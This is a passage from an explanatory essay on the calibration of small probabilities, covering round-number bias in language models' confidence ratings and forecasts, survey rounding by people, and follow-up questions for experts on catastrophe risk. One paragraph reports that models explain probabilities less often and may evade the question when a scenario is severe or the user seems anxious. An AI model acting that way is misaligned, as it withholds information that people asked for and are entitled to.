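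These percentages describe what the model will write next, not how likely the event is. They depend partly on what the model has learned about the event and partly on which numbers usually follow such words in its training text. People presumably write 1%, 5% and 10% much more often than 0.007%, so a model trained to predict human text will tend to do the same.

A model that works through a problem in writing can sometimes avoid this. If it finds records of 3 accidents in 70,000 flights and divides the two numbers, it should write 0.0043%, however rare that number is in its training text. This tendency matters most when the model has no data to calculate from.

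### Clustering on a scale from 0 to 100

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) measured how strongly models favour particular numbers. Six models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, 1,319 school mathematics problems and 817 questions about common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence with a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

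| Model | Commonest rating | Share of ratings | Share of the three commonest | Different ratings used | Correct when giving the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
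| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |

No model used more than 28 of the scale's 101 numbers. Each model's most common rating was also too high. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the rating for absolute certainty on about two-thirds of the questions, and 21% of those answers were wrong.

Dai and Wang then tried shorter scales. They measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to what the model's accuracy would allow, so a score of 1 means no information is lost. All six models, and a seventh added for this comparison, scored higher on a 0 to 20 scale than on a 0 to 100 scale. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. A 0 to 5 scale was too coarse.

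The models still favoured round numbers when the scale had unusual limits. On a scale from 0 to 73, only 15 of the 74 whole numbers are multiples of five, but these made up 71% to 83% of the ratings, depending on the model. On a scale from 3 to 38, they made up 58% to 68%, and some ratings fell well outside the scale, as many as 21% for Qwen3-30B. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the ratings clustered near the top, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered little more than one point.

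Dai and Wang also looked at the token probabilities for two of the models. On the scale from 0 to 100, over 92% of the probability among the leading candidates was on multiples of five, compared with under 70% on the scale from 0 to 20. Multiples of five make up a similar share of both scales (21 of 101 numbers and 5 of 21), but the shorter scale leaves out 90, 95 and 100, which the models chose most often. The difference fits the idea that models repeat numbers common in their training text, although Dai and Wang did not count the numbers in that text.

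*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found the same pattern when models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Qwen3-32B used eight different confidence values for the whole collection and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confidence values also clustered, whether or not it reasoned in writing first.

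### What this means for events near 0%

These studies asked models how sure they were of their own answers, and most of the ratings were near 100%. Neither study asked about rare events in the world. Dai and Wang also required whole numbers, so a model couldn't have answered 0.5%. We therefore don't know which numbers models favour below 1%. Models write small probabilities in the same way as larger ones, so they probably favour some of them too, perhaps 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

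The advice to use a scale from 0 to 20 doesn't work for rare events if the scale is linear, because each step is worth five percentage points. Asking for a number between 0% and 1% might give finer answers, but the ratings on the scale from 60 to 100 suggest that a model may not spread its answers over a narrower range when told to use one.

A confidence rating of 100 implies that the answer has no chance of being wrong, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers with this rating were wrong about one time in five. Many of the test questions tend to mislead, so the error rate would be lower on easy ones, but a model's claim of certainty is clearly not enough to establish a probability of 0.01%.

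*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is more severe or the user sounds anxious. Models may therefore evade questions about extinction, so researchers should count refusals and evasions as well as record the probabilities. If a model refuses more often in one format than in another, the remaining answers can't be compared fairly.

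### Probability words

If a model is asked for a word instead of a number, it doesn't have to choose digits, but few words describe small probabilities. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

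The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but gave higher probabilities to "unlikely" and "improbable". They put "possible" at about 51% on average, while people put it at 37%. So if a model calls a side effect unlikely, a patient may think the risk is smaller than the probability the model gives that word.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models could convert a number into a word and back. They gave a model a random whole number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase for that probability. In a separate query, they gave it the phrase and asked for a number. If 12 becomes "unlikely" and "unlikely" becomes 20, the error is 8 points.

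Each model did this 150 times. Their answers took only 8 to 23 different values, and the average error ranged from 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 to 27.7 for Llama 3 8B, a small older model. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the models did worse. Even the best result is useless for rare events, because an error of 4.5 percentage points is 450 times as large as a probability of 0.01%. The test also used random whole numbers, so it included nothing between 0% and 1%.

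When the researchers also asked for explanations, most models gave steadier answers, but some explanations revealed serious mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale or defaulted to 50%, and once put "impossible" at 90%. gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had judged how likely someone was to type the prompt itself. Researchers who record only the number won't notice when a model has answered a different question.

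### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest remedy for round numbers is to tell the model to avoid them. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this instruction among 38 prompts on four models from 2024. The models answered 100 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

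| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the bias towards round numbers | +0.011 (worse) | No |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 (better) | Only in a simpler analysis |
| Think in frequencies | −0.014 (better) | Only in a simpler analysis |
| Split the event into parts | +0.007 (worse) | No |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 (worse) | Yes |
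| Give odds, then revise them under several assumptions | +0.023 (worse) | Yes |

The last row comes from a second study, which also included two reasoning models. Besides asking for odds, the prompt in that row told the model to invent related statements, revise its odds for each and finish with a number from 0 to 100, so the result doesn't show that odds are a bad format. The frequency prompt did best, but in the second study, combinations that included it brought no reliable improvement.

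These results are weak evidence about rare events. The average forecast was between 43% and 48% for every prompt in the first study, so most of the questions were far from the extremes. The Brier score also hardly changes when a forecast goes from 1% to 0.01%. An instruction could therefore have made small probabilities ten times more accurate without showing a clear benefit in this experiment.

A prompt should at least allow small answers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) asks models to finish with a probability in the form "NN%" and adds that decimals are allowed. The two letters could suggest a two-digit number, so for rare events it would be safer to omit the pattern and say that the answer may have as many decimal places as necessary. An example such as "0.001%" would make this clear to the model, but it could also anchor its answer.

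### Repeating the question

If the software draws tokens at random, the same model can give 1% in one run and 0.1% in the next. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater that researches each question several times independently. It reports that single runs were too unstable to rely on and that a simple average of many runs was hard to beat. Asking another model to read all the forecasts and choose a final number made the results worse, because that model gave too much weight to outliers. A version that looked for disagreements between the runs and searched for facts to settle them worked better.

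Most evidence for averaging comes from ordinary questions, where the kind of average hardly matters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, asked 12 models for five forecasts per question. OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model, had a Brier score of 0.136 using the mean of its forecasts and 0.135 using the median.

With rare events, the choice can matter enormously. Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question 100 times. It answers 0.01% in 99 runs, but reverses the scale in the other and answers 90%. The mean is

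(99 × 0.01% + 90%) / 100 = 0.91%,

which is 91 times the typical answer, while the median is still 0.01%. The researcher should look at every answer far from the rest and read the explanation. A high answer that follows from a misread scale can be thrown out, but one that follows from a danger the other runs overlooked may be the most useful answer of the hundred.

Averaging repeated answers can also create meaningless precision. If a model writes 1% in 63 runs and 0.1% in 37, the mean is 0.667%, but the model never wrote that number, and the split may reflect how common the two numbers are in its training text. In the study by Merdjanovska and colleagues, averaging four confidence values per question reduced the share of the five most common values from 92% to 45%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.238, and averaging cost four times as much.

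More randomness doesn't remove the preference for round numbers either. Dai and Wang raised the *temperature* setting from 0 to 1, which makes the model pick less probable tokens more often, and 88% of GPT-5.2's ratings on the academic questions were still multiples of five.

### Comparisons with reference events

A model may be better at ordering events by probability than at putting numbers on them, as people are. The models in Dai and Wang's study used few different confidence ratings, but a randomly chosen right answer would still have a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one between 74% and 88% of the time, counting a tie as half.

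Researchers can also use the combination locks from the engineer's interview with a model. They ask the model to compare the dam disaster with each lock in a separate conversation. They should ask for each comparison twice, reversing the order of the two events, in case the model favours whichever comes first.

The conversations have to be separate because a model that can see its earlier answers will probably stay consistent with them, which would hide informative contradictions. For example, the model might judge the disaster more likely than opening a three-dial lock on one random try, but less likely than opening a five-dial lock, which is harder to open. If such contradictions are common, the researcher should report a range that covers the conflicting answers.

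Comparisons may not help. A model can easily calculate that a lock with four dials has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening. But it may then start from a familiar number for the disaster, such as 1%, and compare that with the lock, so its answer would only repeat the number it would have given anyway. Nobody seems to have tested the method on models using events of known probability.

### Asking for a power of ten

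Another untested option is to ask for the order of magnitude directly. To write 0.0001%, a model has to get a string of zeros right, while "10 to the power of −6" needs only one digit for the size. Dai and Wang's results give some reason to try a scale from 0 to 20 with logarithmic steps. If s is the answer, the probability could be

p = 10^((s − 20) / 2).

An answer of 20 then means certainty, 16 means 1%, 12 means 0.01% and 0 means 1 in 10 billion. Each step up multiplies the probability by about 3.2. The scale gives more likely events higher numbers because Petridis and colleagues noticed in early trials that models sometimes read a scale backwards. The prompt should state the probabilities for both ends of the scale and several points between them.

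Models may well favour multiples of five here too. On this scale, 10 means 0.001% and 15 means 0.32%, so the estimates of a model that used only those two numbers would jump by a factor of 316. The researcher can check for this by asking the question again on a scale from 0 to 22 that starts at 1 in 100 billion. A probability of 0.01% is 12 on the first scale and 14 on the second. If the model answers 12 both times, it is probably repeating a number instead of estimating a probability.

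### Reading the digit probabilities

When a model writes 95, the software discards the probabilities of the digits it could have written instead. Merdjanovska and colleagues use them to calculate an average over the possible answers:

expected value = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d),

where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose a model writes 95, having given the tens digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8. For the units digit, it gave 70% to 5, 20% to 0 and 10% to 8. The tens contribute 90 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2 = 88, and the units contribute 5 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.1 = 4.3. The expected value is 92.3, which the model would probably never have written.

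On four classification tasks, Qwen3-32B wrote at most 12 different confidence values per task. The formula turned these into at least 630 values per task, and 2,227 on one of them. This made doubtful answers easier to pick out. Reaching 98% accuracy on the film reviews required setting aside 39.7% of the answers with the written values, but only 28.1% with the calculated ones.

However, the calculated values were no better calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.235 before and 0.234 after. A finer scale can order answers slightly better while leaving all of them too high or too low.

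For small probabilities, the formula could make things worse. Imagine asking a model to write two digits for an event with a true probability of 0.01%. It writes 00, with a 99% chance of 0 for the tens digit and a 1% chance of 1. The formula gives

10 × 0.01 = 0.1%,

which is ten times too high. The stray 1% may have nothing to do with the event. If the same model puts a stray 1.1% on the wrong digit for an event at 0.0001%, the formula gives 0.11%. The two results are different numbers, but they put the events in the wrong order and hide a hundredfold difference. The random errors that Costello and Watts describe raise people's estimates of rare events in the same way.

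The formula also treats the two digits as independent. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing 05 and a 40% chance of writing 10. The true average is 7. If the model writes 05, the software reports the probabilities for the units digit only given that the tens digit is 0, so the units contribute 5 and the tens contribute 4, for a total of 9. Merdjanovska and colleagues point out this approximation and consider it reasonable because the tens digit matters most. The tens digit does matter most for an answer near 95%, but for a probability below 1% it should always be zero.

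It would make more sense to apply the idea to powers of ten. Say a model gives a 60% chance of writing −4 as the exponent, 30% of writing −3 and 10% of writing −2. The average exponent is −3.5, which means 0.032%. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives 0.136%, about four times as much, because the unlikely −2 dominates. Neither figure has been tested against real events, and both describe what the model might write, not a spread of beliefs that we know it to have. (They also differ from the frequencies that Parulekar and Liu estimate, which concern how often a model produces a rare output.)

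Many users can't try these methods because they have no access to the token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that don't provide them. Repeating the question many times gives a rough substitute but costs more.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Alur and colleagues found that models hedge towards 50%. A model might give 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%, or 95% to one that is already certain, with the explanation that something unexpected could happen. If models hedge low probabilities in the same way, they will give 5% to events that are practically impossible.

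A common correction is *Platt scaling*, which stretches forecasts away from the middle. In the form given by *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), it takes the logarithm of the odds, multiplies it by a number a, adds a number b and converts the result back into a probability. Researchers choose a and b to fit earlier forecasts with known outcomes. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) instead used a fixed a of √3, or about 1.73, and no b. This is what it does to low forecasts:

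| Model's answer | After correction | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 0.035% | 29 |
| 0.01% | 0.000012% | 850 |

For ordinary questions, the correction is mild, and whether it helps depends on the system. Alur and colleagues report large gains from similar corrections, but in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. For rare events, the correction changes the model's answer completely. Fitting a to forecasts between 5% and 95% gives no evidence about whether 0.01% should become 1 in 8.5 million.

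### Forecasts of real events

The best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on forecasting questions in general. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that it could not statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, scored better than the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation.

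*The copier line*, a critic's reply, compares the entries with the market prices supplied with the questions. Of the entries with enough results to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once the analysis corrected for the 527 tests. Part of the systems' accuracy may therefore come from the bettors' prices.

Models do much worse without such help. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no prices, news or search. On questions from after the models' training, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Always answering with the overall share of questions that resolved "yes" would have scored about 0.216, which is only slightly worse.

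These are averages over all questions. The most direct evidence about very low and very high probabilities comes from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 models on 1,367 events, three-quarters of them in sport. It grouped the forecasts into ranges ten percentage points wide and compared each range with how often the events happened. In the lowest range (0% to 10%) and the highest (90% to 100%), o3 was almost always right.

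This is a good result for ordinary forecasting, but the lowest range contains every probability that matters for rare events. Suppose a model answers 1% for 1,000 events whose true probability is 0.01%. There is a 90% chance that none of them will happen. The model's answers will then look almost perfect, off by only one percentage point, although each is 100 times too high.

When a model strongly disagrees with a market, the market is usually right. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) found that models lost most bets they made on such disagreements, though the few wins paid so well that the bets could still be profitable overall. In one of the wins, bettors were nearly certain about the amount of rain, but public weather forecasts contradicted them. The market also gave a higher probability to more than three inches of rain than to more than two, which is inconsistent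 because any amount over three inches is also over two. So a model can sometimes correct an extreme probability, but in this case the model had public forecasts and a logical error to work from, and neither is likely to be available for human extinction.

Training models on more forecasting questions may not teach them to estimate small probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a die. The right forecast for rolling a six is 1/6, but each roll gives only a yes or a no, so a model that answers 1/6 never gets the highest reward, and on any single roll some wrong answer scores higher. For an event with a probability of 0.01%, there would be 9,999 noes for every yes on average, and a model could score very well by always answering zero. Levy got better results by training models to match market prices instead of outcomes.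 That would help with rare events only if their market prices were accurate, and a market that trades in whole cents on the dollar can't show a probability between 0% and 1%.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that asks models about a set of events with probabilities below 1% and checks whether their answers distinguish 1% from 0.01%. There also seems to be no direct comparison of models' answers in percentages and in the 1-in-X format, so we don't know whether changing the format would shift their answers by six orders of magnitude, as it did for the public in the tournament's surveys, or hardly at all.

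The experiment would need events with known probabilities, spread evenly from 10% down to 1 in 10 million. Three sources of such events would test different abilities.

| Events | How researchers know the probability | What accurate answers would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws, such as opening a lock | Arithmetic | The model can write small numbers in that format |
| Rare causes of death or equipment failure | Official records | It can recall or estimate frequencies |
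| Future events with many similar cases, such as a particular flight having to land at another airport | Counting the outcomes | It can tell rare events apart in advance |

A model might do perfectly on the locks and still answer 1% for everything in the last row. That row also needs the most data, because only about ten of every 100,000 events with a probability of 0.01% will happen, which is barely enough to check the average. A model could make 100,000 forecasts, which no expert would do.

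For each event, the researchers would use the four groups proposed earlier for people, which combine either percentages or the 1-in-X format with ten examples or none. They could add the power-of-ten scale as a fifth group. Each answer should come from a new conversation, and the percentage prompt should allow decimals. With 60 events of the first two types, four groups and 50 repeats, each model would give 12,000 short answers.

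The main result would be how much a model's answers change when the true probability changes. For example, events with probabilities of 1% and 0.01% are two orders of magnitude apart. If a model answers 2% and 1%, its answers are only 0.3 orders of magnitude apart, which is 15% of the true difference. If another model answers 0.1% and 0.001%, its answers differ by the full two orders of magnitude, although both are ten times too low. The second model would be far more useful, since a researcher who had measured the error could correct it by multiplying the answers by ten.

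## Interpreting rounded answers

Researchers can check a language model's answer within seconds by asking the question again in another format, but they usually can't do this with people who answered a survey last year. A single "0%" is hard to interpret on its own, but the person's other answers show how finely they tend to use the scale, which limits what the 0 could have meant.

### Where the answers pile up

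Much of the evidence on how people round probabilities comes from the Health and Retirement Study, which has surveyed Americans over 50 since 1992. Every two years, interviewers ask thousands of people for the "percent chance" of various events, from 0 (no chance) to 100 (certain). The surveys from 2002 to 2014 each included 22 to 38 such questions about health, personal finances and the economy.

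*Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) studied rounding in the 2006 answers. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) extended the work to all seven rounds. The table shows how people answered four of the questions.

| Event | 0 or 100 | 50 | Other multiples of 10 | Other multiples of 5 | Any other number | No answer |
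|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living to 75 or beyond | 20.4% | 21.9% | 39.0% | 13.4% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Losing one's job within a year | 40.5% | 12.9% | 32.1% | 9.8% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Mutual funds gaining value within a year | 9.3% | 24.7% | 37.8% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 15.7% |
| Paying over $8,000 in medical costs within a year | 26.0% | 7.9% | 41.9% | 16.2% | 7.1% | 0.9% |

Multiples of five made up more than 92% of the numbers people gave for each event, and language models favour them too. In 2014, 32.3% of workers put their chance of losing their job at 0, while only 3.5% chose a number from 1 to 4. Almost every worker has some chance of losing their job, so many of those zeros must be small probabilities that people rounded down.

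About half the respondents rounded less near 0 and 100 than in the middle. For example, they might use 5 and 95, but only multiples of ten between 30 and 70. About 5% did the reverse. The share who rounded less near 0 and 100 was 61% for questions about personal finances, 45% for health and 40% for the economy.

Rounding matters most for rare events, because a percentage point makes the most difference near 0. But few people answer in single percentages near the ends of the scale. In the classification by Giustinelli and colleagues, only 9% of people did so for questions about the economy, 11% for health and 23% for finances.

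Rounding habits are also fairly stable. When the researchers sorted people into seven categories, from those who gave no answers to those who gave the least rounded ones, about 80% were in the same or a neighbouring category two years later. People with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests rounded less, and people over the age of 80 rounded more.

### From a rounding habit to a range

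Because a person's rounding habits are stable, an analyst can use all of that person's answers to interpret each one. Giustinelli and colleagues do this in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers determine how finely the person rounds. They group the answers by subject and, within each subject, separate the ends of the scale (0–24 and 76–100) from the middle (25–75). In each part, they look for the finest unit the person has used at least twice, or once if the person has been at least as precise in another subject. Someone who answers 5, 30, 60 and 85 to four questions about finances therefore counts as rounding to the nearest 5 at the ends and the nearest 10 in the middle.

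Manski and Molinari had accepted a single answer as sufficient evidence. The stricter rule reduces the risk that the analyst will overestimate how precisely a person answers and infer a range that may not contain their belief. Underestimating precision is less harmful because the range is wider than necessary but still contains the belief.

In the second stage, the researchers replace each answer with a range as wide as the person's unit, centred on the answer and cut off at 0 and 100. The 5 becomes 2.5–7.5%, and the 30 becomes 25–35%.

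Suppose a teacher and an actuary fill in the same questionnaire about various dangers, using whole percentages. The teacher answers 0, 10, 20, 40 and 90, all multiples of ten. The range for the teacher's 0 would run from −5% to 5%, which the cut-off reduces to 0–5%. The actuary answers 1, 3, 40, 60 and 98, using single percentages near the ends. Giustinelli and colleagues would treat the actuary's 1 as exactly 1%. But if the actuary rounds to the nearest whole number, as the form requires, the belief could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%.

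The actuary's 1 is precise enough for some decisions. The £100 billion safety programme described earlier breaks even at a probability of about 0.06%, and the actuary's whole range is above that. Given the teacher's 0, the programme could be worth many times its cost or nothing.

When a form accepts only whole percentages, an actuary who believes a risk is 0.4% will write 0, and so will one who believes it is 0.0001%, although these beliefs differ by a factor of 4,000. The actuary's other answers, however precise, can't show which belief led to the 0. An actuary who believes the risk is 0.6% will write 1, so two similar beliefs, 0.4% and 0.6%, look like the difference between an impossible event and a possible one. If an analyst took the 0 at face value, the risk would disappear from the calculation, so it is safer to read it as 0–0.5%.

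If a form allows any number, an analyst could apply the same method to ratios instead of percentage points. Suppose a forecaster answers only in powers of ten, such as 10%, 1% and 0.01%. If the forecaster rounds to the nearest one on a logarithmic scale, an answer of 0.1% could stand for anything from 0.032% to 0.32%. For someone who also uses numbers such as 0.05% and 0.2%, it would stand for about 0.07% to 0.14%. Nobody appears to have tested this version. It would need many answers from each person. The Health and Retirement Study had an average of 107 per person over the seven rounds, far more than an expert will give in one interview.

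In the journal version of their paper, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) also checked their method using answers from 2016. The method still assumes that each person has a definite belief near the number they gave, but some answers of 0, 50 and 100 may not reflect such a belief.

### What 0, 50 and 100 may mean

When surveys ask about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, surprisingly many people answer 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found that this excess vanished when people saw a scale with explicit options instead of producing a number themselves. They concluded that some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", as in having no idea.

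A few such answers can dominate the average for a rare event, as the language model's one reversed answer did in the earlier example. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, warns that taking the 50s at face value biases any statistic for the whole group. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, consider how to correct for this by redistributing the excess 50s.

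Lillard and Willis (2001), in *Cognition and Wealth*, offer a broader theory that also covers answers of 0 and 100. They analysed the 1998 round of the Health and Retirement Study, in which 52% of answers were 0 or 100 and another 15% were 50. They suggest that people have a spread of possible probabilities in mind and report whichever seems most likely. Someone who knows a lot about an event has a narrow spread with one peak, perhaps at 30%, and says 30. With less knowledge, the spread widens until its highest point is at 0 or 100, and the person gives that answer. Someone who knows very little has peaks at both ends, can't tell which is higher, and says 50.

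For rare events, the most likely probability can be much lower than the average one. In the Bayesian method applied to the Space Shuttle, a belief is equivalent to seeing *a* losses in *m* imaginary flights. The average probability is a / m. For small probabilities, the most likely value is

(a − 1) / (m − 2) if a is more than 1, and 0 otherwise.

Two losses in 200 flights give an average of 1% and a most likely value of about 0.5%. One loss in 100 flights also gives an average of 1%, but the most likely value is 0. If Lillard and Willis are right that people report the most likely value, a person whose average is 1% will say 0 unless they are as sure of it as if they had watched more than 100 flights. For human extinction, nobody has close to that many trials to go on. A calculation of expected deaths needs the average, so taking the reported 0 literally would leave out a 1% risk.

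Lillard and Willis tested the theory with a warm-up question about the chance of sunshine tomorrow. In places and months where people gave higher chances on average, fewer said 0 and more said 100, while 50 was most common when the average was near the middle. This matches the theory, but rounding to the nearest of 0, 50 and 100 would produce a similar pattern. Lillard and Willis also found that people who gave fewer of these three answers held a larger share of their wealth in risky assets, as one might expect if their beliefs were more definite.

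A more direct test is to ask people what they meant. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) did this with 1,255 participants without dementia in the 2016 round. After participants gave the percent chance that they would develop dementia, the interviewer asked whether the number was exact or whether they had been rounding or approximating. Those who had been rounding could give a new number or a range.

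| First answer | Said it was exact | Had rounded, then gave a single number | Gave a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 8.3% | 15.5% |
| 50 | 27.9% | 23.6% | 47.6% |
| All participants | 34.8% | 14.3% | 46.5% |

These results count against both theories. People who had said 50 were hardly more likely than others to give a range, and their ranges were no wider. Most people who had said 0 insisted on it, which is hard to explain if 0 usually stands for a wide range of possibilities. However, *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (Gouret, 2016) estimated the extent of rounding from a different set of questions and classed a majority of the 50s as grossly rounded, so the meaning of 50 may well depend on the question.

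The word "exact" is also ambiguous for small probabilities. Someone who believes the probability is 0.2% but thinks the interviewer wants a whole number can honestly say they meant 0. In the swine flu study described earlier, some people who had marked 0 chose a small positive probability once they saw finer options. An "exact" zero is therefore weak evidence that the person considers the event impossible.

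### Convenience or vague belief

Manski and Molinari suggested that people may round to make a definite belief easier to communicate, or because they don't have a definite belief. In the dementia survey, about 14% of participants had rounded a belief they could state more precisely, and 47% had only a range in mind. Half of the ranges were at least 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth were at least 80 points wide.

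*Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys* (Dovern and Glas, 2025) asked German households why they had rounded. The households had assigned probabilities to ranges of inflation over the next year, and 92% had used only multiples of five. Of the 2,174 that gave a main reason for rounding, 41% said the round numbers were their actual expectations, 24% wanted to simplify the answer and 14% cited uncertainty. The probabilities had to add up to 100%, which is easier with round numbers, so convenience may matter more here than when people judge a single event.

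People can also misjudge why they round. Dovern and Glas measured each household's uncertainty by how widely it spread its probabilities across the inflation ranges. Households that rounded more were more uncertain on average, but those that gave uncertainty as their reason for rounding were no more uncertain than the rest. Earlier research on professional forecasters, by contrast, found more rounding among those who expressed less uncertainty. One proposed explanation is that forecasters who rely more on their own judgement both round more and become overconfident. An expert may therefore answer "1%" because they are sure of it, because they are unsure, or because a round number is convenient.

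### Follow-up questions

To find out which, an interviewer has to ask about the particular answer. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether each number was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. This could identify people who write 50 for "no idea", but not an expert who rounded 0.01% up to 1%. For a catastrophe, the interviewer could ask:

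1. "By 1%, did you mean about one chance in a hundred, or just that it is very unlikely?"
2. "If you could write any number, including decimals or 1 in X, what would it be? You may give a range."
3. "Would 0.1% describe your view equally well? What about 0.01%, or 10%?"
4. "Do you have one probability in mind, or do you think the risk is probably tiny but could be much larger? If so, how likely is each case?"

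The third question should help most in distinguishing experts who rounded for convenience from those whose beliefs are vague. An expert who rounded 0.8% to 1% will reject the alternatives, while one with only a vague belief may accept several. This question introduces new numbers that could anchor the expert's answers, so it should come after the expert has answered the second question freely. The fourth question checks whether the expert gave the most likely probability instead of the average.

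Follow-up questions can change small answers considerably. In the dementia survey, people who settled on a very small probability tended to have started with a higher one. Giustinelli and colleagues treat the later answer as the true belief and conclude that people at first overstate very small probabilities. But random error in the later answers could produce the same pattern, because some people would end up with a very small number by chance. Many people also gave a range that didn't include their first answer, so rounding alone can't explain the change. An interviewer should keep both answers and ask the expert to explain any large difference.

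### What "1%" may stand for

If five experts each write "1%" for the chance that a catastrophe will kill a billion people by 2100, follow-up questions could reveal five different beliefs.

| What the expert had in mind | Reply to the follow-up questions | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| About one chance in a hundred | Rejects 0.1% and 10% | 1% |
| One chance in 10,000, but the form seemed to require a whole number and 0 would have meant "impossible" | Writes 0.01% as soon as decimals are allowed | 0.01% |
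| "Very unlikely", with no number attached | Accepts 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% equally | A range of 0.01% to 1% |
| A risk that is probably one in a million, with a 10% chance that it is really 10% | Describes both cases | An average of 1%, with both cases |
| No idea, but had heard other people say 1% | Can't rule out anything from 0% to 50% | No estimate |

The fourth expert's average comes almost entirely from the less likely case, since 10% × 10% = 1%. Ruling out this case would lower that expert's estimate to one in a million, but might hardly affect the estimate of an expert who meant one chance in a hundred.

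The expert who meant only "very unlikely" can't settle the decision about the £100 billion programme, because the range from 0.01% to 1% includes the programme's break-even point. If the analyst has only the five original forms, all the experts appear to support the programme. In that case, the analyst should repeat the calculation with 0.01% and tell the government that the recommendation depends on what the experts meant.

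## Testing whether small probabilities carry information

Follow-up questions can show that one expert means 1% and another means 0.01%, but not whether either expert can tell such risks apart. Testing that requires comparing their probabilities with what happens, which is difficult when so few of the events occur.

### How many non-events it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of a series of unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1% were right every time, the chance of n non-events in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5%, the usual level for rejecting a hypothesis, after 299 events. For a forecaster who says 0.01%, it takes 29,956. (This is the rule of three again, since 3 / 0.01 is 300 and 3 / 0.0001 is 30,000.)

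If a forecaster says 1% when the truth is 0.01%, 300 questions would usually be enough to detect the error, because there is a 97% chance that none of the 300 events will happen. If the forecaster says 0.01% when the truth is 0.0001%, detecting the error would take about 30,000 questions.

An event that happens is much stronger evidence than one that doesn't. An event is 100 times as likely to happen if its probability is 1% rather than 0.01%, but only 1.01 times as likely not to happen if its probability is 0.01% rather than 1%. It takes about 463 non-events to offset one event, so a single unexpected event can determine how a forecaster is judged.

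All this assumes that the events are independent. Asking whether each of 300 banks will fail next year is closer to asking one question than 300, because a financial crisis could make many of them fail together. A forecast of human extinction by 2100 can be tested only once, and nobody would be alive to record the result if extinction occurred.

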